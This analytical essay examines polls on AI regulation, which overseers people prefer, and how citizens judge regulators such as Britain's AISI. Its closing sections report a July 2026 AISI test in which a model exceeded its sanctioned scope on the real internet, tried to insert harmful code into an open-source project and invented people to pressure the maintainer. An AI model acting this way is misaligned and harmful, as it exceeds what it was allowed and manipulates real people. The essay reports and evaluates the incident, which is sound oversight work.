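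Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, may have inflated the institute's most quotable figures. The institute also asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with three statements, and between 82% and 86% agreed with each. The most popular was that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. These figures are higher than any for the eight oversight questions. An off switch may really be more popular than a review process, and the agree-or-disagree format may also have raised the figures. Either way, the 86% is a poor guide to how many people would accept an actual rule with drawbacks.

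Wording also changes the gap between the parties, so polls can be cited to show either that AI regulation is a partisan issue or that it is not. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of both parties supported mandatory testing before release. Annenberg's respondents were judging the government while a Republican was president, and some Republicans who want testing may have been reluctant to criticise him.

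### Data centres with and without rules

Polling on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, gives the clearest example of how the alternative offered changes people's answers. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to compare an identically worded ban on local data centres with two alternatives. The ban won by 57% to 21% against data centres with no AI-specific rules, but lost by 38% to 47% against data centres whose AI systems would be subject to safeguards.

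Sampling error cannot explain a fall of 19 points. The institute's stated margin of error, 4.2 points, implies that its weighted sample is about as precise as a random sample of 540 people. Even if only half the sample saw each pairing, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points. Roughly a third of the people who chose the ban in the first pairing seem to have objected more to unregulated data centres than to data centres themselves.

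It is less clear which safeguard persuaded them. The regulated option combined safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks, and job protections such as worker retraining. Voters who worry about unemployment might have switched for the retraining alone. To find out, the institute would have needed a conjoint experiment that varied each safeguard separately.

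Other pollsters, whose questions did not mention safeguards, got different figures on data centres. In the Annenberg survey, 49% opposed new construction in their area, 21% supported it and 30% were neutral. Quinnipiac found 65% opposed in March 2026 and 72% in September, according to 최. Annenberg's neutral option probably explains some of the gap in the spring, since people with weak objections could choose it instead of opposing construction.

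### Safety against American control

Fathom's *AI Governance* describes a national survey from spring 2026 on what Americans would give up for regulation. Fathom is a nonprofit that wants independent experts to have a formal role in overseeing AI. Respondents first rated twenty principles by importance, then rated principles again with tradeoffs attached, and finally chose between principles that might conflict.

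Mentioning drawbacks made little difference. Verification of AI systems still had an importance rating of 86% "even if it slows innovation", and accountability had 87% despite the liability risk for companies. The third stage asked people to choose between international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people at most intellectual work) and the United States keeping full control of its own course. Coordination led by only 49% to 41%, and Republicans were the only group to prefer national control. When no trade-off was mentioned, 83% had supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence until people understood the risks better.

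A phrase like "even if it slows innovation" mentions a tradeoff but doesn't make respondents choose, so they can call both verification and innovation important. Quinnipiac's 86% for independent standards has the same weakness, and 69% in that poll also thought it important to compete with China. A question that forces a choice between the two goals is a harder test of support for regulation.

Majorities also generally favor caution when the question sets it against competitiveness. In a Quinnipiac poll, 81% chose safety over leading the innovation race. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Americans therefore seem willing to accept slower progress and some loss of competitive advantage. They are much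 more divided about giving other countries a say in American decisions.

Other surveys show a similar pattern on international rules. The Maryland researchers found 77% in favour of working toward a treaty on large-scale AI when their question did not mention loss of control. The AI Policy Institute found 55% in favour of coordinating standards with allies and 26% against, one of the lowest levels of support in its survey. If these results hold, an international overseer would start with far less public support than a national one, and would need more legitimacy from other sources to make unpopular decisions.

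### Whether sponsors produced the majority

The AI Policy Institute and Fathom both have a stake in the result, and each presented its findings as a case for action. Pollsters with less at stake also found large majorities. Quinnipiac University pays for all of its own polls, according to a methods note from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and it found 86% support for independent standards, compared with the 71% support for mandatory testing that the AI Policy Institute found. In a poll by Fox News, whose audience is largely conservative, nearly eight in ten registered voters called government action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

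The institute defends its method by citing a 2023 test in which the polling firm YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions word for word and got similar results. That is reassuring about the institute's opt-in panel, but not about the questions, since their wording didn't change.

The sponsor's influence is easier to see in the presentation. One heading in the institute's report puts Republican support for every oversight measure tested above 65%, but elsewhere the report gives 61% for government-led standards. It also says that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with safeguards. Those figures can hardly come from the question that offered a choice between a regulated data centre and a ban, because only 47% of all voters chose the data centre. They match the question that offered a choice between regulated and unregulated data centres, where respondents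 could not reject both.

Pollsters with no position on the policy can also give too strong an impression of agreement. *Common Ground 2026* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) reports surveys of 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, where between 75% and 83% wanted a new federal agency for AI. The researchers asked about these proposals because earlier surveys had found majorities for them in both parties. The results therefore show that agreement on these proposals extends across the competitive parts of the country, but not how common agreement is across AI policy as a whole.

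Sponsorship therefore doesn't explain why a majority wants regulation, though it has some effect on which figures people hear. A poll that an AI developer paid for and worded as it preferred would be a harder test of that support than any of these.

### Did AI affect votes in November 2026?

People can want regulation without caring enough to vote for it. Evidence from the November 2026 midterms supports this objection more than the others. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that only 1% of voters in its post-election poll named AI as what drove their vote (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue. AI ranked tenth of eleven issues in a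 Gallup poll.

Yet 55% of Ohio voters, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi told pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes new AI regulation, reports these figures too. The two sets of results answer different questions. Voters can call any number of issues a major factor but can name only one as most important, and most, worried about the economy, were not going to name AI. The share of voters who treated AI as decisive is probably close to the first set of figures, and the share who gave it some thought may be closer to the second.

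Exit polls do not show that AI changed many people's choice of candidate. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed a data centre in their community and that most opponents backed Democrats. But Democrats were already more worried about AI, so many of these people would have voted Democratic anyway. Few Americans told AP-NORC that either party had an advantage in handling AI. Leading the Future, a political network with money from technology investors, supported candidates in both parties. Voters who cared about regulation may not have known which candidate to choose.

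Results were less ambiguous when voters could decide a question directly. In 40 of 41 local ballot measures, the side opposing data centre development won. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures to restrict or oppose data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. These votes are stronger evidence than a poll because they have real consequences. But they cover a small part of the country, and 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio. Some restrictions were bans or moratoriums, while others only required approval or changed zoning. Residents also objected to electricity bills and water use, so a vote against a data centre was not necessarily a vote for AI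 safety rules.

*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) gives more direct evidence on candidates, from an experiment run before the election. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. They described a local candidate whose party and position on AI varied at random, and asked whether the position made people more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. In the states that Trump won most heavily, Republican candidates lost support if they backed federal preemption, which would stop states from making their own AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies had campaigned against preemption before it ran the survey, but the AI Policy Institute also found that only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating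 AI.

Toscano and Stone assigned the positions at random, so they could show that a candidate's stance changes what people say about that candidate. They advised readers to take reports of vote-switching "with a grain of salt", and the election supported that caution. According to CBS News, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area in November, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their own party's candidates.

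## Which overseer people prefer

People who agree that AI needs regulation often disagree about who should do it. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because pollsters ask about different tasks. A person can sensibly want different bodies to write the rules, run the models, test them, answer for any harm and order a product off the market.

### Who should write the rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. The two political scientists recruited at least 2,000 people in each country from online panels in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one from every pair. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

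- whether the purpose was to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation
- whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the regulation
- whether it would apply at the national or the international level

A proposal's purpose had by far the largest effect. Proposals aimed at safety were 12.5 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation. Proposals gained 2.9 points if government authorities, rather than technology firms, developed the rules, and the same amount if the rules were international.

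The two proposals in a pair often shared a feature, and a shared feature could not influence the choice. The proposals had different purposes in about 57% of pairs, and the overall figures imply that the safety proposal won about 61% of those pairs. When a government proposal was paired with one from technology firms, the government proposal won only about 52 or 53% of the time.

When the popular features conflict, the estimates imply that respondents would choose a safety rule that firms wrote for a single country over an innovation rule that governments agreed internationally about 53% of the time. On average, then, people cared more about what a rule was for than about who wrote it. They didn't reject company rules outright. On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), proposals from technology firms scored only 0.07 points lower than proposals from governments, and both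 averaged above the midpoint.

This preference for government looks weak next to the AI Policy Institute's American poll, in which respondents preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. This is partly because the institute asked only about that choice, while Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents had to weigh it against two other features. The experiment also had no "not sure" option, so people with no opinion had to pick something, which pulls every result toward 50%. Inattention probably mattered less. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but preferences were only slightly stronger among those who passed.

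The order of the questions mattered more. The preference for government was 4 points stronger in the second set of comparisons than in the first, and 3 points stronger in the third. Since it averaged 2.9 points overall, it must have been only about half a point in the first set. The safety preference showed no such change. Respondents may have needed practice before they paid attention to who would write the rules. If so, many people have no settled view until something makes them think about it.

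### Where the pattern breaks

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added in each country. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks an effect small enough to be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
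| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Brazilians leaned slightly toward rules written by technology firms. South Africans appeared to lean the same way, but that estimate is much less certain. Under 4% of the South African sample had a low level of education, so some of those respondents were counted as up to 16 people each. After weighting, the 2,026 South Africans provide about as much information as 300 unweighted respondents. The same problem affects India and, to a lesser degree, Britain, where the 2,029 respondents are equivalent to about 440.

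Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in countries with less capable states are more open to private alternatives, which could explain why Brazil and South Africa leaned toward firms. This is a conjecture they made after seeing the results, since they had predicted before the survey that people would prefer government. In both countries, people leaned toward firms on the workplace questions but not on policing or warfare.

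Across the whole sample, government led firms by 4.6 points for rules on policing and 3.4 points for rules on warfare, but by only 0.6 points for rules on AI at work, which is indistinguishable from zero. This may be because people think companies already run the workplace, while the police and the army belong to the state. None of the three topics resembles testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about what people want from AISI and its American counterpart.

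China was the only country where who made a rule clearly mattered more than the rule's purpose. Chinese respondents preferred national to international rules, and Americans had no clear preference. People in the other five countries favoured international rules, most strongly for AI in warfare. Fathom's American respondents were reluctant about coordination when it competed with national control, and this reluctance may therefore be typical of countries that lead in AI rather than of the whole world.

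Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The first group's preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger, and its preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker. Left-right ideology had little effect on any of the three choices. Officials and legislators mostly come from the more privileged group, so they could easily overestimate how much the rest of the public cares about who regulates AI and underestimate how much it cares about safety.

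### A survey in which innovation won

Another international survey seems to contradict the preference for safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey by Google and the polling company Ipsos that asked respondents to choose which was more important. Advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation was chosen by 58%, and protecting industries through regulation by 41%. In Germany, 63% chose innovation and 37% chose regulation, whereas German respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred safety over innovation by 21 points.

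The reversal probably comes from the different alternatives each survey offered. Lundgren and Tallberg set innovation against "people's safety against AI harms". Google and Ipsos described the benefits of innovation as science and medicine, and the purpose of regulation as protecting industries that AI might disrupt. A person could consistently choose medical progress over protecting an industry and safety over faster innovation. Of the surveys here, Google and Ipsos's is the closest to a developer's own poll on regulation, and Google has an interest in the answer. Even with their wording, about two in five people chose regulation.

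### Who should run advanced AI

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults for RAND, a research institute, in March and April 2025. Respondents rated on a ten-point scale how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. 78% chose 6 or higher, and 48% chose 10.

The researchers then asked whom respondents would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, private firms, no oversight, and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who picked another option chose one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

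Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion. This is plausible, since Stanford HAI cites a 2025 survey of all fifty states by the Civic Health and Institutions Project in which more than a third of Americans were not sure whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. But the RAND list had no "don't know" option, and respondents who had thought carefully and trusted nobody on the list would also have chosen "none of the above". So would those who wanted an independent nonprofit, which the question about monitoring had mentioned as a possible overseer but the list left out.

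The larger difficulty is the phrase "manage and operate". Someone who wants OpenAI to run its own models under strict government supervision should answer "private firms", yet the paper presents the answers as views on who should oversee AI. Sargent and colleagues chose the wording deliberately because they thought the public would find it easier to say who should run the systems than to judge abstract governance arrangements. Some proposals for governing AI do restrict who may operate the most powerful models. Even so, the result is better evidence of who people think should run AI systems than of who they think should inspect the operators.

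Partnerships may also have done well because they are a compromise for people who value both a company's expertise and a government's authority. Like the US government's voluntary testing agreements with developers, the public-private option involves both sides, but respondents were not told how the partnership would work or who would have the final say in a disagreement.

Americans' views on monitoring were related to the overseer they chose. Sargent and colleagues estimated how each attitude changed the odds of choosing a particular body over "none of the above", holding the other attitudes and the respondent's age, sex and income constant. Compared with people who rated monitoring 5 out of 10, those who rated it 10 had nearly three times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership and about 1.7 times the odds of choosing the US government. Their odds of choosing private firms were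 about 40% lower.

The enthusiasm for multinational partnerships seems to conflict with the American results in the conjoint experiment. This may be because a partnership would presumably include the United States, and respondents could choose one without giving up national rules. Many of them also saw AI as a national contest. In the same survey, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who were more worried about China leading in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

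### Who is responsible and who can say no

Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (April 2026) reports the result that looks most favorable to self-governance. In its survey of 2,840 registered voters, 43% said the companies that build AI should be primarily responsible for keeping it safe, while 28% chose the government and 26% an independent third party.

Companies came first partly because support for outside oversight, 54% in total, was split between government and a third party. When a poll offers only "government or companies," people who want an independent body have to choose the closer of the two, and many probably choose government.

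"Responsible" is also ambiguous. An airline is responsible for the safety of its planes because it has a duty to maintain them and deserves the blame if it doesn't, but a regulator can still ground them. Similarly, a voter who names AI companies may mean that they should carry the duty and the blame, without wanting them to judge whether their own products are safe.

Other results from Verasight's survey suggest that many voters understood the word this way. Of those surveyed, 57% wanted the government to regulate AI significantly, 34% wanted some regulation and 9% wanted minimal regulation. Even if all of that 9% named companies as responsible, 34% of voters must have both named companies and wanted at least some regulation, which is about four in five of those who named companies.

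Still, some respondents who named companies as responsible probably did want lighter outside control. Among people who had voted in the 2024 primaries, 71% wanted significant regulation, more than in any other group. These voters were also less likely than other respondents to name companies (37% against 46%) and more likely to name a third party (31% against 23%). Verasight suggests that politically engaged people may trust the developers less.

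British evidence separates responsibility from authority more clearly because one survey asked about both. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, ran the survey of 3,513 UK residents with the Alan Turing Institute. It announced the results in *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) and published them in full in *How do people feel about AI* (2025). When asked who should be most responsible for ensuring that people use AI safely, 58% of respondents chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies developing AI. Respondents could evidently give more than one answer, since the two figures add up to more than 100%.

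The researchers also asked how important it was that the government or regulators, and not just private companies, could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm, and 88% said it was important. Since at most 12% disagreed or had no opinion, at least 46% of respondents must have both named companies as most responsible and wanted public authorities to have this power. That is at least about four in five of the people who named companies.

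Younger people in both countries put more responsibility on companies than older people did. In Britain, people aged 18 to 44 named companies more often than a regulator, while people over 55 named a regulator more often. In the United States, 47% of voters under 30 named companies, and about a third of those over 50 preferred a third party. These surveys cannot show whether younger people will change their minds as they age, but the British researchers found a similar pattern two years earlier.

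### An independent regulator with powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about regulation in more detail in a late 2025 poll of 1,928 UK adults. Imogen Parker, who works at the institute, reports in *Great (public) expectations* (2025) that 89% thought independent regulation of AI was important and only 1% thought it "not at all" important. She also reports that 89% wanted the government or regulators to be able to halt the use of harmful AI products, 85% wanted them to be able to remove such products from public access, and 82% supported mandatory safety tests.

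CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* describes the first 89% as support for an independent regulator "equipped with enforcement powers", which combines two results that Parker lists separately. Only 11% of respondents withheld support for independence, and at most another 11% withheld support for the power to halt a product, so between 78% and 89% backed both. The magazine's version is therefore roughly right about public opinion.

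None of these questions included a drawback, and the institute campaigns for binding regulation. Another item in the poll did include one, and 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. But like Fathom's similar wording, it did not make respondents choose between alternatives. In the same poll, 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector ahead of the public when regulating AI, which helps to explain why respondents wanted independence as well as powers.

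An older survey shows how people reacted to the idea of an AI safety institute before any existed. The polling company Deltapoll conducted the *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government unit. It surveyed about 1,100 people in each of nine countries shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and founded its institute. The government published the survey in October 2023.

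In every country Deltapoll surveyed, more than half supported a government-backed institute that would test whether powerful AI was safe. Support ranged from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy and was 62% in Britain. Agreement that independent experts should test powerful AI ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore, which put it 14 points above support for the government-backed institute in Britain. Deltapoll did not vary the wording at random, and the two questions differed in other ways, but the gap is consistent with American results in which support fell when a question emphasized government.

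The 62% measures public approval of the idea of an institute, not confidence in AISI, which didn't exist when Deltapoll did its fieldwork. The question about the institute also covered only testing, and not whether the institute should be able to stop a release, which AISI still cannot do.

Little research has examined how people think a regulator itself should be built. In *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, Rozas and Pérez-Durán ran a conjoint experiment with 1,200 people in Spain. Respondents compared imaginary EU agencies for AI that differed in the make-up of their management board and ethics review committee. The features included how the agency represented member states, which outside groups took part, and whether it could make binding decisions. The conference abstract gives the design but no results. The results should show whether people trust a body more for having powers or for having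 the right people in charge, which the British polls cannot separate.

The best Spanish evidence so far concerns attitudes toward AI regulation rather than its design. In *Citizens' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain*, Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues (2026) found that support for regulation depended strongly on confidence in several levels of government, including the EU, and on the expectation that regulation would solve problems. They connect this to output legitimacy, which comes from results. The strongest predictor was a person's general view of markets and the state, and supporters of free markets were less keen on regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology had almost no effect on which type of regulation people preferred, but this is a different question. Ideology may affect how much people want the state to regulate even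 if it doesn't affect which regulator they choose.

Two experiments on other subjects suggest something similar. *What drives trust in regulatory agencies* describes an experiment with 752 decision-makers in six countries, including politicians, officials and people from regulated organisations. Their trust in an agency depended on how well it performed, not on whether it was national or European. Ordinary citizens may reason differently, since they seldom see an agency's performance. CORDIS's *Public Trust in Contemporary Europe* summarizes a conjoint experiment in Ireland, France and Germany on EU rules for online platforms. In the preliminary results, people supported stricter enforcement under certain conditions, and were more supportive of rules aimed at harmful content and at platforms from outside the EU.

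### Trust in governments at home and abroad

People can prefer government to companies as the overseer of AI without trusting their government to do it well. In an Ipsos survey of 30 countries in spring 2025, reported by Stanford HAI, an average of 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure was 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia, but 39% in Britain and 31% in the United States, the lowest of all.

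The Pew Research Center asked a similar question at about the same time and got a more favourable answer from Americans, with 44% trusting their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% distrusting it. The surveys used different samples and different wording. Pew's "effectively" is mostly about ability, while the other survey's "responsibly" is closer to integrity. Some Americans may think their government is able to regulate AI but doubt that it would do so in good faith. The 13-point gap between the surveys is a reason not to rely on either figure alone.

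Pew also found that a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Trust in the EU varied among its members, with people in Germany and the Netherlands among the most trusting and those in Greece and Italy among the least. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own government (44%).

Lundgren and Tallberg described international rules only as rules that many countries would agree on together. A respondent could picture an agreement led by Brussels or one in which Beijing had a veto, and the Pew figures suggest that people would react to these very differently. A survey question about "international" rules probably measures support for cooperation in general better than support for any actual body.

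Trust in government also poorly predicts where people want government to write the rules. In the Ipsos survey, 65% of Indians and 55% of South Africans trusted their governments on AI, far more than in Britain or the United States. Yet British and American respondents in the conjoint experiment preferred government to technology firms, while Indians had no clear preference and South Africans seemed to lean toward firms.

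Comparing trust in government with trust in companies helps somewhat to explain which overseer people prefer. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people generally had more confidence in technology companies than in their government, and that this gap was especially wide in India and South Africa. Government lost its advantage in those two countries, even though confidence in it was fairly high.

Across the whole sample, people with less trust in technology companies more strongly preferred government rules, as did people with more trust in government. These two effects often work against each other in the same person, because people who trust companies also tend to trust government (correlation 0.44). Even respondents with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred that government write the rules, perhaps because they could like a company and still not want it to regulate itself.

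## How citizens judge expertise they cannot check

Few citizens can check the work of whoever oversees AI developers. Leidorf-Tidå and König suggest in *Designing for trust* that people's trust in AI systems may therefore depend less on the systems than on what they think of the regulator. Citizens have to form that opinion from signs other than the tests of the systems.

### Expertise and honesty

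In the early 1950s the American psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale traced a source's credibility to whether people think it knows the truth and whether they think it is willing to tell it. People may see a developer that tests its own model as expert but doubt its honesty, since it gains from a good result. They may consider a consumer group honest but doubt that it has the technical knowledge to judge the model.

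In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students articles on questions such as whether a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible in the near future. Every student read the same text, but some believed the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others believed it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, a net 23% or so of students moved toward the article's position when they thought the source credible, compared with about 7% when they did not, although both groups learned the facts equally well. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. If warnings about AI work in the same way, an oversight body's credibility matters most in the first days after it issues one.

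### Four substitutes for checking

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice should choose between experts. A novice can rarely follow the experts' arguments, but can look at their credentials, their interests, their track record and whether other experts agree with them. Each of these criteria has a counterpart for AI overseers.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) draws its staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. These backgrounds suggest expertise, but they don't suggest honesty to a citizen who distrusts spies or technology companies.

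The British government has put £360 million into AISI, so no developer pays for its tests. But AISI depends on developers for access to their models, which a citizen who looks only at the budget will miss.

Citizens can judge an AI overseer partly by whether it admits mistakes. Its failures mostly stay hidden until an incident, so its behaviour after one is some of the best evidence they will get about it.

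Citizens can look at whether experts agree, but Goldman warned that extra experts add weight only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. Suppose two experts are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If they judge independently and agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If one copies the other, the chance is still 80%. Likewise, ten commentators who repeat an institute's press release add no evidence beyond the release itself.

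### Awareness of the institutes

No well-known survey seems to have measured public trust in AISI, or how many people have heard of it or its American counterpart, now called CAISI. The large polls on AI use questions about "the government", "an independent regulator" or an imaginary institute. Any claim that the public trusts or distrusts AISI is therefore a guess based on attitudes to government.

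Adding AISI's name to a poll would not solve this. In 1980 George Bishop and his colleagues reported that about a third of the people they interviewed in the Cincinnati area gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that the researchers had invented, though far fewer did so when first asked whether they had an opinion. If a poll asks people to rate CAISSI without that first question, a similar share might give an opinion while knowing only its initials.

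Britain's Food Standards Agency has a better method of measuring trust. Its regular survey asks people whether they have heard of the agency and how much they know about it, then asks only those who know something about it whether they trust it. Roughly nine in ten have heard of it, so plenty of people are left to answer the trust question. If 8% of adults had heard of AISI, a poll of 1,000 would include about 80 of them, and the margin of error on their trust would be about 11 points. A 3-point margin would require more than 13,000 respondents. The 8% would also be unusual, probably following politics or technology closely, so their answers would be a poor guide to how everyone else would react on first hearing of the institute.

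Without a baseline, nobody can show that any event, including those described below, raised or lowered public trust in either institute.

### Does openness earn trust?

Advocates of open government often argue that institutions which publish more will earn more trust. Applied to an AI overseer, the argument needs three premises:

- What the overseer publishes reaches the public.
- The people it reaches understand it.
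- What they understand makes them think better of the overseer.

These weaknesses multiply, so publishing a report can hardly change public opinion directly, even under fairly generous assumptions. Suppose 10% of adults hear about an overseer's report on a test that went wrong, and half of them understand roughly what happened. Of those, 60% think better of the overseer and 40% think worse. The net gain is a fifth of 5%, or one percentage point, which a poll of 1,000 people could not detect. The report has to work through journalists, legislators and specialists who read it and whose judgement other people rely on.

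Experiments on government transparency mostly test the third premise, because the researchers give participants the information directly. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen found in *Transparency of Public Decision-Making* (2010) that people who saw more of a local council's deliberations thought the council less competent. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reported experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. Transparency had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust in both countries, and the negative effect was stronger in South Korea. In Sweden, Jenny de Fine Licht found in *Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011) that information about how officials set health care priorities could lower trust. Openness can have this effect because it shows people that real deliberation is messier than they imagine.

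Other experiments are more encouraging. *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2014) found that decision-makers could gain as much legitimacy by explaining their reasons afterwards as by making the whole process public. *Transparent Communication about Negative Features of COVID-19 Vaccines Decreases Acceptance but Increases Trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested descriptions of vaccines on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Frank statements about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to be vaccinated.

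The difference may be that the health authorities disclosed a product's drawbacks, while the Dutch council exposed its own workings. If so, an AI overseer would gain trust by reporting that a developer's model behaved badly, and lose some of its reputation for competence by reporting its own errors. No experiment seems to have tested this for AI overseers, but AISI had to report both kinds of fault at once in the summer of 2026.

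### AISI's test of July 2026

AISI sets models hacking challenges on simulated networks to learn what a criminal could do with the models. In late July 2026 it ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of those runs a model acted against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project, software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

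AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, which is more worrying than the overall rate of 10 in 122. But later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind, so the nine runs were not independent and the rate is a poor guide to how the model would behave elsewhere.

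AISI (2026) followed this up on 23 October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why the model did it. The underlying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), describes replays of the episode in a simulation with no internet connection. The researchers gave the model more and more information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 still carried on, though when asked directly it usually said that doing so would harm someone. Six of the seven models they compared showed some version of this mismatch.

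### Competence and candour

The case against AISI's competence comes largely from its own report. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, but had no live monitoring of the exercise. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and a general security alarm did not detect it until 28 July. Some of the instructions contained errors that led the model to conclude that the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI had earlier judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

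In its favour, AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alarm, reviewed all 122 and notified the people affected. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and that it could resume most of its work.

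All of this concerns AISI's ability to contain a dangerous test. Whether AISI measures a model's abilities accurately is a separate matter, consistent with Mayer and colleagues' view that ability is specific to a domain. The October study is better evidence of AISI's accuracy, but citizens cannot assess its methods and must again rely on other experts' judgment.

AISI's decision to publish is weaker evidence of candour than it looks. The maintainer had already challenged the code in public, and GitHub, which hosted the project, knew about the activity, so AISI could hardly have kept the whole episode quiet. Admitting something that nobody else could have found out is stronger evidence. AISI did this when it disclosed the errors in the instructions and the lack of live monitoring, both within a week of the alarm.

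AISI also released some of the instructions it had given the models. According to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had not done this after similar incidents. Publishing the instructions let the security expert Bruce Schneier check AISI's account. He agreed that the model had gone beyond its assignment, but noted that it "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions". The release is close to O'Neill's idea of usable evidence, since it gave outsiders the means to correct AISI.

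AISI wrote both reports on its own accident, and it benefits from an account that emphasises the model's conduct. Anthropic benefits from one that emphasises the test, and its first statement stressed the "deliberately permissive conditions". The two organisations agree on the main facts. They worked together and shared their findings, so their agreement is not fully independent, but it carries some weight because their interests differ. A review by the independent evaluator METR would carry more weight. AISI said in August that it intended to arrange one, and in October that it was sharing the transcripts for that review.

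A reasonable citizen could conclude that AISI was careless about containment in July and has been mostly frank about it since. A critical review from METR, or a second incident under the new controls, would justify a harsher judgement.

### What the press and experts made of it

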